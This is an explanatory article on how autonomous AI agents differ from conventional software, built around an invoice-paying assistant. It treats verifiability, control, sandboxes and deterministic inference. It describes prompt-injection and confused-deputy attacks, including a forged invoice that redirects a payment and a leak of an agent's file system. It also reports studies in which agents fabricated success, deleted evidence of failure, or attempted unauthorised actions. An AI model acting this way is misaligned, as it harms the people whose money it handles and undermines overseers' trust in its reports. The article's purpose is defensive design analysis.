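# Conventional software architecture and autonomous AI agents

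## What are deterministic, human-written software and autonomous agents?

Conventional software consists of programs whose behaviour people wrote in advance as instructions for a computer. Payroll systems, web browsers and operating systems all work this way. An autonomous AI agent is a newer kind of system in which no person specifies the individual steps. Instead, a trained neural network, usually a large language model, runs in a loop. Its output specifies the next action, ordinary software carries out that action, and the result goes back into the network.

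Agents run on the same computers as other software, and those computers were designed for people. Anzar recounts in *Computers were built for humans. Big Tech is redesigning them for AI* that, from the mainframe to the smartphone, a person started each operation and the computer responded. An agent that books travel might instead watch fares for weeks and buy a ticket once certain conditions are met, with nobody at the keyboard. Engineers disagree about whether the older architecture can keep such a system verifiable, predictable and under control. Part of the disagreement comes from using terms that each cover several different things.

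### Three properties of conventional programs

*Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes the classical program as "a deterministic sequence of instructions with well-defined inputs and outputs". This description combines three properties that need not occur together.

A program is *deterministic* if it gives the same output every time it starts from the same state with the same input. The computer scientist Edward Lee (2021) argues in *Determinism* that determinism is a property of an engineer's description of a machine, not of the physical machine, and that it depends on what the engineer counts as input. For example, a script that stamps each payment with the time is deterministic only if the clock reading counts as input. *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* lists single-threaded programs, which carry out one instruction after another,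 among the deterministic descriptions that have served engineers well. Programs that run several threads at once can give different results depending on the order in which the threads' instructions run, so a good deal of conventional software isn't deterministic.

Whether a person wrote the software's behaviour in advance is a separate question. In a conventional program, the code determines what happens in each situation, including those the programmer never thought of. People write a neural network's training procedure, but that procedure produces the numbers that determine the network's answers.

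The remaining property is that the software is built on *layers with stated contracts*. A contract is a published promise about what a component does when another program calls it correctly. In *Understanding how software works*, the software architect Sebastian Hans (2026) distinguishes this property from determinism. He rarely needs to look beneath his own code because the layers have contracts, but he could if he had to because the transformations between layers are deterministic. A layer that breaks its contract has a bug, which somebody can find and fix.

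A program can be deterministic, be written by a person, or run on a platform with documented behaviour, and it can have any one of these properties without the other two. A heating controller might consist of a table of learned numbers on a hand-soldered circuit board with no documentation. It is deterministic because the same temperature always produces the same valve setting, but nobody wrote the numbers or guaranteed how the board behaves. If a hobbyist writes a ten-line dice game for that board and draws the throws from electrical noise, a person wrote all of the game's behaviour, but its results vary and the board's behaviour is still not guaranteed. A language model that picks at random among likely continuations of a text can run on an ordinary Linux server, whose processor and operating system have published specifications. However, nobody wrote the model's answers, and they can change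 from one run to the next.

An AI agent is roughly like the language model on the Linux server. Its foundations are conventional software whose contracts still hold, and the two gaps are in the model that runs on top of them. Removing the random draw would narrow only one gap, because the model would be more repeatable but there would still be no code for anyone to read. Hans complains that when AI writes a program, no contract specifies how a request in English becomes finished code, so a disappointing result is not a bug that anyone can fix in the usual way.

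Software that combines features of both is also common. A script that an agent writes and runs may be deterministic and rest on well-documented layers, though no person wrote it. In a review covered by The Decoder's *New review paper argues code is how AI agents think and act*, researchers in Illinois and at Meta and Stanford count such scripts as a part of long-running agents, separate from the model and the infrastructure, and think that research has neglected them.

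### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its accounts mailbox. Suppliers send invoices by email, and the agent is to read them and pay them. It has six tools:

- search and read the messages in the mailbox;
- open attachments and extract their text;
- look up a supplier's bank account and the matching purchase order in the company's records;
- submit a payment to the bank;
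- send an email;
- ask a member of the accounts staff for a decision.

The company could write a conventional program for this. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a guide for business customers, describes traditional automation as rigid scripts with every step mapped in advance. Such a script works well as long as all suppliers fill in the same form, but it has trouble with a photographed invoice or a message that reads "please ignore the last one, we forgot your discount". A language model can often handle both. That flexibility is the reason to use one, but it also means that nobody has a list of everything the assistant might do.

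The assistant must pay every valid invoice once, in full and on time, to the account in the company's records. It must record each payment and ask the staff when an invoice does not match its purchase order. It must never pay an account that is not in the records, pay the same invoice twice, pay more than €5,000 without a person's approval, pass confidential mail to outsiders, or alter the payment record.

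These rules are a first draft of a *specification*, a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. The €5,000 limit is nearly precise enough, because a computer can compare two numbers. "Valid invoice" is much less precise, because someone has to determine whether the goods arrived and whether the price was the one agreed. Prohibitions tend to be easier to make precise than duties, but the rule about confidential mail is an exception, because almost any useful reply to a supplier reveals something from the mailbox.

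### One pass through the loop

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a *model* as a learned function from a context to an output. The context is whatever text, images or video the model receives in a single call. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model, which supplies the context, runs the tools and keeps the records. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to send everything relevant each time.

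*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The same steps would work for the invoice assistant. Suppose a paper supplier has sent a bill for €1,840.

| Step | What happens to the invoice | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Build the context | Standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, earlier messages and the new email go into one input | Ordinary code |
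| Call the model | The model produces a request to look up the supplier | Model |
| Read the output | The harness finds a tool's name and arguments, or finds a final message and stops | Ordinary code, steered by the model's output |
| Run the tool | A database query fetches the supplier's account number | Ordinary code |
| Return the result | The account number joins the context | Ordinary code |
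| Check the length | If the context has grown too long, a shorter version replaces it | Ordinary code sets the trigger; a model may write the summary |

The loop then repeats. The next output might be a request to pay €1,840 to the account just found, and a later one might be a short message to the user that the bill is settled. Bolin calls the whole process from a user's message to the final reply a "turn", which may contain hundreds of tool calls.

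*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) similarly divides its agent's loop into six phases, only one of which is the call to the model. The other five are ordinary code, but this count slightly understates the model's role, because the code doesn't contain the sequence "look up, compare, pay". The model's outputs determine that sequence, one pass through the loop at a time. The model also decides when to finish, unless the harness sets a limit.

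This arrangement makes an agent easier to audit. Codex sends the accumulated conversation with every request, and until it shortens that conversation, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A company that stored these prompts could later see nearly everything the model had received before a payment, but not why the agent made it.

Writers differ over what else the harness is for. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) treats it as a system for managing context, with every other component serving that aim. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the harness runs tools and enforces isolation, but leaves all reasoning to the model and does not re-evaluate its outputs. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, says a harness needs a loop, a tool interface, context management and at least one control that works whether or not the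 model follows its instructions. If the model outputs a request to pay €50,000, for example, De Macedo would want ordinary code to check the amount against the limit before the request reaches the bank. His paper gives a reason to include such a check but does not measure how well these checks work.

Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguish agents from *workflows*, which are programs that call a model but follow an order of steps fixed in advance by code. An invoice workflow might fetch each email, call the model once to extract the amount and supplier, and leave the comparison and payment to code. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, praised them for defining "agent" at all, because most people who use the word assume that everyone shares their meaning.

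The meaning of "autonomous" is no more settled. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, reserves the term for systems that can change their own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. The invoice assistant does neither, so it would count as automated under the standard. Engineers who call an agent autonomous usually mean only that nobody specifies each step it takes.

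### Verifiability, predictability and control

*Verifiability* means that people can check, by proof, test or record, whether a system meets a stated requirement. *Predictability* is how well someone can tell in advance what the system will do on new inputs. *Control* is the ability of the people responsible for the system to limit, stop and correct it. Determinism does not guarantee all three.

Deterministic software can be unpredictable in practice. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns any text into a string of digits of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a string with no visible relation to the old one. People designed the function, and anyone can test a program for it against the published standard, but nobody knows a practical way to find the digits for a new text without running the function.

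The study of chaos in physics also shows that determinism does not imply predictability, as *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) states. For an example in everyday computing, Garland, James and Bradley (2013), in *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance*, built models to forecast the processor and memory loads of programs on Intel-based computers. The loads were easy to forecast for some simple programs, but not for gcc, a widely used compiler. They conjectured that complexity can overwhelm a deterministic forecast. They studied the compiler's load over time, not its output, so the result does not mean that its translations were erratic.

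Predictability also comes in degrees, and it differs from quality. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same expected performance, 62.5%. One system's success depends on how winding the road is, so a passenger can judge the risk before setting out, while another's follows no simple pattern. Similarly, an invoice assistant that gets 2% of bills wrong is manageable if those bills are all handwritten, because the company can send handwritten bills to staff. Errors on a random 2% would be much worse because the company couldn't tell in advance which bills to send.

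On this view, Hans overstates the case when he calls the results of prompting a language model "impossible to predict". He cites an incident in September 2026 in which someone talked Muse, Meta's personal agent, into disclosing the contents of its file system. He attributes this to the failure of a safeguard that should have stopped the agent from complying. The incident shows that Meta had not ruled out such a failure, but not that nobody could estimate how often such failures happen or which kinds of request lead to them.

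General-purpose models are hard to verify because, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out, there is no specification to check them against. The invoice assistant is easier to verify because at least some of its rules can be made exact, even though the model inside it was not trained for a specific task.

The same paper takes control to mean that people can, at any moment, halt a system, overrule its decisions and correct its mistakes. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) treats controllability as a property in its own right, and covers how people observe a system's state and how control passes from one party to another. None of this requires knowing what the system will do next. For example, a program that types random characters on a computer with no network connection is unpredictable, but it cannot make a bank transfer. A predictable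 system can also be out of control, such as a script that pays salaries on the 25th of every month when the only person with the password has left the company.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* approvingly quotes the view that predictability is a prerequisite for effective human control. One might reply that a spending limit, like an I-beam or a fence, works without anyone having to predict an agent's behavior.

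An accountant supervising three hundred payments, with time to check only ten, needs some idea of where the mistakes will be. A stop button helps only if someone presses it before the payment goes through.

### Terms from computer security

*Least privilege* is the rule that each component should have only the permissions its task requires. The invoice assistant needs to read supplier records but not change them, so its database login should be read-only. The assistant then can't use that login to replace a supplier's account number, even if the model makes a mistake.

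The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. For the €5,000 limit, it includes the code that compares the amounts, the store of approvals, and the operating system and processor they run on. If the limit exists only as a sentence in the assistant's instructions, the model is also part of the trusted computing base. Designers can keep the model out by putting the check in a reference monitor, a small component that examines every access and that nothing can bypass or alter.

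A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that restricts the files, processes and network a program can reach, and often its memory and running time. It protects only against what runs inside it. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers the agent's own tool for running commands, while tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits. A sandbox around the program that opens attachments would not restrict the payment tool, which has to reach the bank.

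*Prompt injection* is text in the data an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction, such as a line in an invoice directing payments to a different account. Codex labels each part of the prompt with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, but the instructions and the outside text still reach the model as one prompt. Conventional programs have a related weakness when they paste a user's text into a database command, but programmers can reliably fix it by passing the text separately, as data. With the invoice assistant, anyone who knows the address of the accounts mailbox can send text that the model will read.

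## Which assumptions of conventional computing do agents break?

Operating systems, databases and cloud platforms all rest on assumptions about the programs that use them. Steinder and Franke, who work at IBM, argue that agents break several of these assumptions. They compare three periods by the basic unit of software that computers ran. From the 1950s to the 1980s, that unit was the program, which shared one machine's processor and memory with other programs. From the 1990s to the 2010s, it was the service, a program that others reach over a network and that a platform such as Kubernetes restarts when it fails. They expect it to be the agent in the period now beginning.

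On their account, programs and services give the same output for the same input, while an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. A program changes its own memory and a service changes its own state, but an agent sends emails and moves money, often irreversibly. Engineers check the message routes between services beforehand, whereas an agent's routes emerge during the task. A capable agent under pressure may also misreport its status, which programs and services report accurately.

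This comparison makes older software look better than it was, because some of it already acted on the outside world. Payroll programs, for example, were printing cheques in the 1970s. Steinder and Franke partly allow for this by separating the problems of acting on the world, which would remain whatever made the decisions, from the problems caused by the model's randomness.

Five assumptions matter most for the invoice assistant:

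| Assumption | What changes with an agent | Was it true before? | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code fixes a program's behaviour before it runs | The model's output determines each step during the run | Roughly, for simple programs; never fully for concurrent or distributed ones | The harness and the tools do what their code specifies |
| Instructions stay separate from data | Both reach the model as one text | Not in the hardware, but engineers built reliable barriers | Those barriers still work outside the model |
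| A program can safely hold all of its user's authority | A stranger's text can affect how the agent uses that authority | No | The operating system confines the agent to its account |
| Programs report their status faithfully | A model can produce a convincing false report | Only when they had no bugs and no hostile author | Records that other systems keep |
| A person at the interface slows harmful actions | The agent calls tools directly | Not for scheduled scripts | Code can hold an action until a person approves it |

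### Behaviour fixed in advance

If a program's code determines everything it does, an engineer can search the code for dangerous operations without running it, repeat a failed job to reproduce the failure, and list the permissions the program needs before anyone installs it. Steinder and Franke point out that all of this becomes harder with an agent. For example, if the invoice assistant pays a bill twice, running it again on the same email may produce a single payment, and the engineer then learns nothing about what caused the double payment.

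Concurrent and distributed software has long had this problem. If two warehouse computers both try to sell the last box of paper, the outcome may depend on which message arrives first, and an engineer who investigates a double sale may never manage to reproduce it. Steinder and Franke reply that engineers treat such variation as a fault to remove or contain, not as something useful. A better reply is that people wrote every branch of the warehouse program, whereas no line of the invoice assistant's code contains the decision to pay twice. Once the engineer works out which order of messages causes the double sale, she can find the lines responsible and change them.

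Steinder and Franke also overstate how much a program's code can reveal when they describe a classical program as "fully analyzable from its binary". Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. They criticize agents because nobody can calculate the longest time one might run, but no general method can do this for ordinary programs either. Engineers who need such a figure, as they do for a car's brake software, restrict the program, for example by capping the number of times a loop can repeat. A harness can cap an agent's loop in the same way.

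Similarly, developers can't list permissions in advance for an agent that finds and uses new services as it works. The invoice assistant has six tools, so its developers can decide what each may access before the assistant runs. The assumption that permissions can be set in advance fails only if designers choose to let an agent find new services itself.

### The contract between architects and programmers

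In *Architecture & Systems are Changing*, an essay on Computer Architecture Today, the blog of a professional group for computer architects called SIGARCH, Dimitrios Skarlatos of Carnegie Mellon University describes a "quiet contract" under which architects offer programmers abstractions, interfaces and transparency. Abstractions hide the hardware's complexity, stable interfaces let programs from decades ago still run on Linux, and transparency lets programmers work with a picture of the machine simple enough to keep in their heads. Skarlatos writes that architects negotiated this contract for a world in which people wrote all the code and designed all the hardware.

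Skarlatos mainly objects that layers hiding hardware from programmers use up processing time and chip area. If agents write the low-level code, he would remove some of those layers. His objection is not evidence that the existing stack fails to control agents. Removing a layer could even weaken control if that layer also restricts what programs can do. Virtual memory, for instance, saves programmers from managing physical memory, but it also stops one program from reading another's data. Skarlatos does ask for interfaces that a machine can check, and he expects architects to verify designs against what they intended.

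Amir Yazdanbakhsh of Google DeepMind comes closer to the question of control in another essay for Computer Architecture Today. He thinks that intelligent systems need new abstractions because their outputs are probabilistic, and he asks at which layers the uncertain outputs arise and how they cross into other layers. In the invoice assistant, the uncertainty arises in the model and reaches everything else through tool calls. If the model misreads €1,340 as €1,840, the bank receives a well-formed request and pays the supplier €500 too much, even though every layer below the model has worked as specified. Yazdanbakhsh wants abstractions to stop such errors from spreading, but he says he does not have a design for them.

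### Instructions and data

Most computers keep programs and data in the same memory, so the hardware does not inherently separate them. For years, attackers exploited this to make machines run data as code. Engineers responded with *data execution prevention*, which marks areas of memory so that the processor does not run anything stored there.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares this protection with the defences developers have tried against prompt injection. The processor enforces its marking whatever the data contains, but a model has no such marking, so only its training determines whether it treats a supplier's email as data. Pirch and colleagues consider the defences worth having but not a robust boundary.

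Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly warns developers in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that no product will eliminate the risk and that they must manage it through careful design and operation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the centre's explanation that a model does not distinguish data from instructions because "there is only ever 'next token'".

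Of the five assumptions, this one most plausibly held before agents and no longer does. The method that keeps a user's text from being treated as part of a database command still works in the rest of the assistant, but it has no equivalent inside the model.

### The confused deputy

On an ordinary desktop computer, a program can usually do whatever the person who started it can do. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) explained why it is dangerous for a program to mix authority from different sources. His example, which he called a nearly true story, took place in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

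1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a system directory. Any customer could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The engineers wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language. They had the compiler write these to a file in the same system directory, and gave it permission to write to any file there.
3. That directory also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output.
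4. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found that they covered the directory, and allowed the request. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did and used that right on his behalf. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's permission to write the debugging output and Tymshare's permission to write the statistics, but its request to open a file did not indicate which permission it was using.

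The obvious repairs did not work well. The compiler could not reject all files in the system directory, because some customers had legitimate reasons to write there. A list of forbidden files would have needed an update whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare's engineers then let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use before opening a file, but some programs soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

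He preferred *capabilities*, references that both identify a resource and give their holder permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his own output file. He couldn't give it one for the billing file, because he has none, and knowing the file's name doesn't grant him permission to use it. Unix-like systems allow something close to this. University of Texas lecture slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, describe a small launcher program that opens the debugging file with limited authority and passes the open file to the compiler. The assumption that a program can safely hold broad authority was false long before agents, and conventional systems have had a remedy for decades, though most programs do not use it.

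### A stranger's invoice and the company's money

The invoice assistant can repeat the Tymshare mistake almost exactly. The company gives it authority to pay from the company's account, and suppliers send it emails containing account numbers. Suppose the payment tool accepts any account number that appears in the model's output. A stranger emails a bill for €1,840 with his own account number, and the model outputs a request to pay it. The bank checks the login, finds that it belongs to the company, and sends the money. The stranger has used the assistant's authority to take money from an account he had no authority over. The €5,000 limit does not block the payment, because the bill is well below it.

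A repair in Hardy's spirit would have the payment tool accept a reference to a supplier in the company's records instead of an account number. Ordinary code would then look up the account, so the stranger could put any number in his email without affecting where the money went.

That repair would not stop the assistant from paying a real supplier for paper that never arrived. *Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes the classic cases, where it is unclear whose authority the deputy is using, from cases involving an agent, where it is unclear what the person in charge wanted done. Capabilities address the first problem, but the assistant can't use them to determine whether the accountant meant to include the bill for the missing paper when she wrote "settle the outstanding bills".

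Colleagues can cause the same problem as strangers. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that uses its own permission to access a resource on the command of a user who lacks that permission. Its example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. One remedy is to run each request with the permissions of the person who made it. This would protect the salaries but not the company's money. The stranger is not a user of the system, so the invoice assistant would run with the permissions of the accountant who started it, who is allowed to pay suppliers.

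Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined whether common software for building agents guards against this. In the title, "capability" means a tool that an agent can call, not a reference of Hardy's kind. He read the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the values in each call, such as the amount and the recipient, against a fixed policy before running it. Developers can add that check themselves.

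Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared request to redirect a merchant's payouts, using a mock payment system. The default code carried out the request, but a policy check placed in front of the tool refused it. Because he wrote the request in advance, the test shows what happens after a bad output but doesn't measure how often models produce one. In his related benchmark, cheaper models attempted an unauthorised action in about 60% of trials on average, and the leading models in about 19%. These attempts took place in a sandbox, and he gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups. One leading model made no such attempts, so a company can reduce the risk by choosing its model carefully, though it would still be relying on the model to refuse.

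### Faithful status reports

Steinder and Franke are only partly right that operating systems detect failures by assuming a process reports its own status truthfully. When a Unix process crashes, the kernel, the core of the operating system, notifies the process that started it without relying on a report from the crashed process. Kubernetes does rely on some services to report their own health, but a healthy report has never been strong evidence that a service works. A broken web shop can return an empty catalogue with the code for "OK", and engineers have had to watch for such failures since the early web. Malicious programs have always hidden what they do.

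Agents can produce a new kind of false report that looks honest. An ordinary program with a bug tends to print the same false message each time the same conditions occur, whereas a model can write a detailed and plausible account of a payment that never happened. Steinder and Franke cite experiments in which agents under pressure fabricated success or deleted evidence of failure. They also note that an error may surface long after its cause. For example, an out-of-date record an agent reads at step 3 might not lead to a visible failure until step 18.

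None of this matters much if the company has another source of information. For example, the harness can check with the bank whether the paper supplier has received its money. But many agents lack even a trustworthy log. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) observes that an operating system's kernel writes the audit record, whereas an agent's record often sits in files that its own tools can change. Pirch and colleagues tested four popular agents and found that three did not protect their log files from tampering. The usual remedy, a log that the program can add to but not alter, is decades old and applies to any kind of program.

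### A person at the interface

Screens and buttons slow people down. Someone who wants to delete four hundred records has to find them, select them and confirm, and may notice a mistake while doing so. Anzar points out that agents do not need these interfaces because they can call the underlying services directly.

The loss matters most for actions that nobody can undo. Steinder and Franke complain that no existing operating system distinguishes between actions that are reversible, actions that someone can compensate for afterwards, and actions that are final. An agent that reads "clean up old records" might take this as permission to delete everything in a table. A supplier might return a mistaken payment, but nobody can take back an email that contained confidential prices.

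Agents change which tasks run unattended. Companies automated the tasks whose steps they could write down and test, and left people the ones that took judgement, some of which agents now take over. Running unattended is not itself new, since scheduled scripts have always deleted files and paid salaries without anyone watching. The friction of an interface was mostly a side effect, and nobody could count on it as a safeguard.

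Developers can put the person back by making the harness wait for approval, but this works less well when there are many requests, because people stop reading them. Pirch and colleagues call this approval fatigue and compare it to the way mobile phone users often grant permission requests too freely. An accountant who approves three hundred payments one by one will probably not study the last hundred, though she might study the four that exceed €5,000.

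### Operating systems already expect untrusted programs

Shared computers in the 1970s ran programs of unknown quality for customers who made mistakes and sometimes cheated. Their operating systems could keep a program out of another customer's files without predicting its behaviour. Much of the case against the conventional stack would therefore surprise an engineer who had worked on one of these machines.

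Pirch and colleagues build on this history by treating the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the kernel, which must enforce its rules even when an attacker has tricked the model. They tried sixteen attacks on four agents that run on users' own machines and accept third-party add-ons. OpenClaw, the best known of the four, stopped none of the attacks, and IronClaw, which its developers designed for security, failed to stop seven. All four leaked one user's data to another. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts, and they mostly used recommended default settings. They conclude that well-known methods from operating systems would fix many of the weaknesses. On this reading, the agents were vulnerable because their developers neglected conventional protections, not because those protections failed.

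Li and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by taking 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looking for each one in current agents. Eleven were present in essentially the same form and 65 were missing, most of them protections such as limits on resources. The count is less reliable than it seems because 84 of the verdicts rest on analysis of documentation and design. When the researchers tested 25 mechanisms on three programming agents, they had to change two verdicts.

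They explain the gap by saying that designers of operating systems assumed a program might be hostile, while designers of agents treated the model as a cooperative part. Their title exaggerates an agent's power by referring to ring 0, the processor mode in which the kernel runs without restriction. An agent running under one employee's account can do anything with that employee's files, but it still can't open files that the operating system reserves for another employee.

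That last point shows the limit of the reply from operating systems, which protect users from one another but offer a user little protection against a program acting in her name. *AgentKernel* (2026) notes that the traditional mechanisms govern access to files, network connections and devices. The operating system can permit or forbid the invoice assistant's connection to the bank, but it can't tell a payment to the paper supplier from a payment to a stranger, because both use the same connection. Only software that handles payments and supplier records can make that distinction. Such software can be conventional, but someone has to write it for each application. Steinder and Franke would rather have a shared platform do much of this work, built on top of Linux and Kubernetes, which they think still isolate agents and store their files perfectly well.

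Companies also have long experience managing unpredictable people. A new accounts clerk may misread an invoice or believe a forged letter, and nobody can inspect her reasoning beforehand. Her employer therefore limits what she can authorize, asks a second person to approve large payments and audits the books. These measures should carry over to an agent fairly well, because they control payments without requiring anyone to inspect the reasoning behind them.

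Controls designed for human clerks would need some adjustment for agents. A clerk has a job and a reputation to lose, which gives her a reason to be careful when nobody is checking. Clerks at different firms also make different mistakes, whereas a forged invoice that deceives one copy of a model may deceive every other copy that receives it. A monthly audit suits a clerk who handles forty invoices a day, but an agent could pay a month's invoices in an afternoon, so the auditor would have to check some of them before payment.

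## Would a deterministic model be predictable?

Some of the variation between the invoice assistant's runs on the same email is deliberate and easy to switch off. The rest comes from rounding in the server's arithmetic, and engineers have recently learned to remove that variation too. A company could then reproduce a bad payment exactly, but it would still need to work out how often the assistant will make bad payments on future invoices.

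### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary code then converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random, which engineers call *sampling*. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token *i* has score *z_i* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

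p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the assistant's next token will be either "pay", with a score of 2, or "ask", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the assistant chooses "pay" 73% of the time. At 0.5 it chooses "pay" 88% of the time, and at 2 only 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "pay" approaches 100%, so at a temperature of zero, software simply takes the highest-scoring token without sampling, which is called *greedy decoding*.

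Computers usually produce random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a developer who stores the seed can repeat the model's random draws at any temperature.

### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the variation to the order in which computers add numbers.

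Models calculate with *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, for example, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because there is no room for the rest of 1,253.4. The computer rounds like this after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total:

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, rounding discards 0.1 because it is too small to change such a large number. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added. The lab also took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, shuffled and added them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals.

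The lab rejects a common explanation for why the order changes, which is that graphics processors (GPUs) have many cores working at once and the order depends on which core finishes first. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit. In the calculations a model performs to produce an answer, the order typically doesn't depend on which core finishes first.

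The order of addition depends on how many requests the server processes together. Suppose each request requires adding 100 numbers. In a large batch, each core can take one request and add its 100 numbers in order. In a small batch, most cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum into five groups of twenty, give the groups to different cores, and add the five subtotals. The two totals can differ in their last digits. The invoice assistant's requests might share a batch with many other customers' requests on a busy morning and with hardly any at night.

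The server as a whole is deterministic, because the same set of requests gives the same set of answers. But no customer controls or sees the other customers' requests. This illustrates Edward Lee's point that determinism depends on what an engineer counts as input.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

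In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern with a smaller model. They ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch they usually diverged immediately, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

Rounding can change a token only when two candidates have almost equal scores. Such a change hardly matters when it determines whether a biography mentions Queens, but it matters more when an invoice assistant is choosing between "pay" and "ask". Near-ties between those two are presumably most common with doubtful invoices.

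The lab fixed the problem by rewriting the three operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition stays the same for any batch size. One of these is attention, which relates each token to earlier ones. The lab's version splits a list of 1,000 entries into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, and keeps the piece size fixed even when a different split would be faster. With the new code, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

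The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved attention routine cut this to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than normal. The lab had not put much effort into making it faster.

### What inference software offers in 2026

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, have both adopted the method. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a switch that makes output independent of the batch, though the feature is still in beta. It works on recent Nvidia GPUs and on some AMD and Intel hardware. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of about 34% for SGLang. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the mode also works when the software samples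 tokens at random.

A request for repeatable output can slow down other requests in the same batch. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use slower routines, and output fell to about 415 tokens per second. Their system generates tokens at full speed and then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size. If it finds a mismatch, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. It skips this check for requests that don't need it. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast routines but controls the size of the batches they receive, partly by padding. It handled 15% to 324% more work than the method that fixes the order of addition, and it does best when every request needs a repeatable answer.

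Changing the hardware can still change the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the GPUs affected answers under greedy decoding, especially in models that write long chains of reasoning. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* adds that fixing the order within a batch does not help when an operator splits the model across a different number of GPUs. A company that wants to replay last year's payments therefore has to keep the same model on an equivalent hardware setup, or rent the model from a provider that does.

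In January 2026, Gond and colleagues wrote that engineers used deterministic inference mostly for debugging and verification, and suggested that its slower speed might be the reason. A slowdown of a third would probably not matter to an accounts department that pays forty invoices a day.

### What replay can and can't do

With repeatable output, an engineer investigating a double payment can rerun the stored prompts and see the same mistake. She can then remove one message at a time until the mistake disappears, which may reveal the text that triggered it. Developers can run a fixed set of test emails after each change to the harness and know that any new answer results from the change. Auditors can also rerun stored prompts, and a prompt that no longer reproduces its stored output is a sign that someone altered the record or the system.

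Replaying a run requires a complete record, including the seed, the model version and the result of every tool call. The harness must also return the stored results without calling the tools again, or the engineer would pay the supplier a third time. Live runs never repeat exactly, because new emails arrive, balances change and the prompt contains a new date. These all change the model's input, and determinism guarantees the same output only when the input is the same.

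In the Feynman test, differences in the last digits of some sums changed a few answers. Rewording usually shifts the scores by much more, which suggests that even a small rewording can alter an answer. A supplier who writes "kindly settle" might get a different action from one who writes "please pay", even if the assistant is deterministic. Most rewordings probably make no difference, but nobody can list in advance the ones that do.

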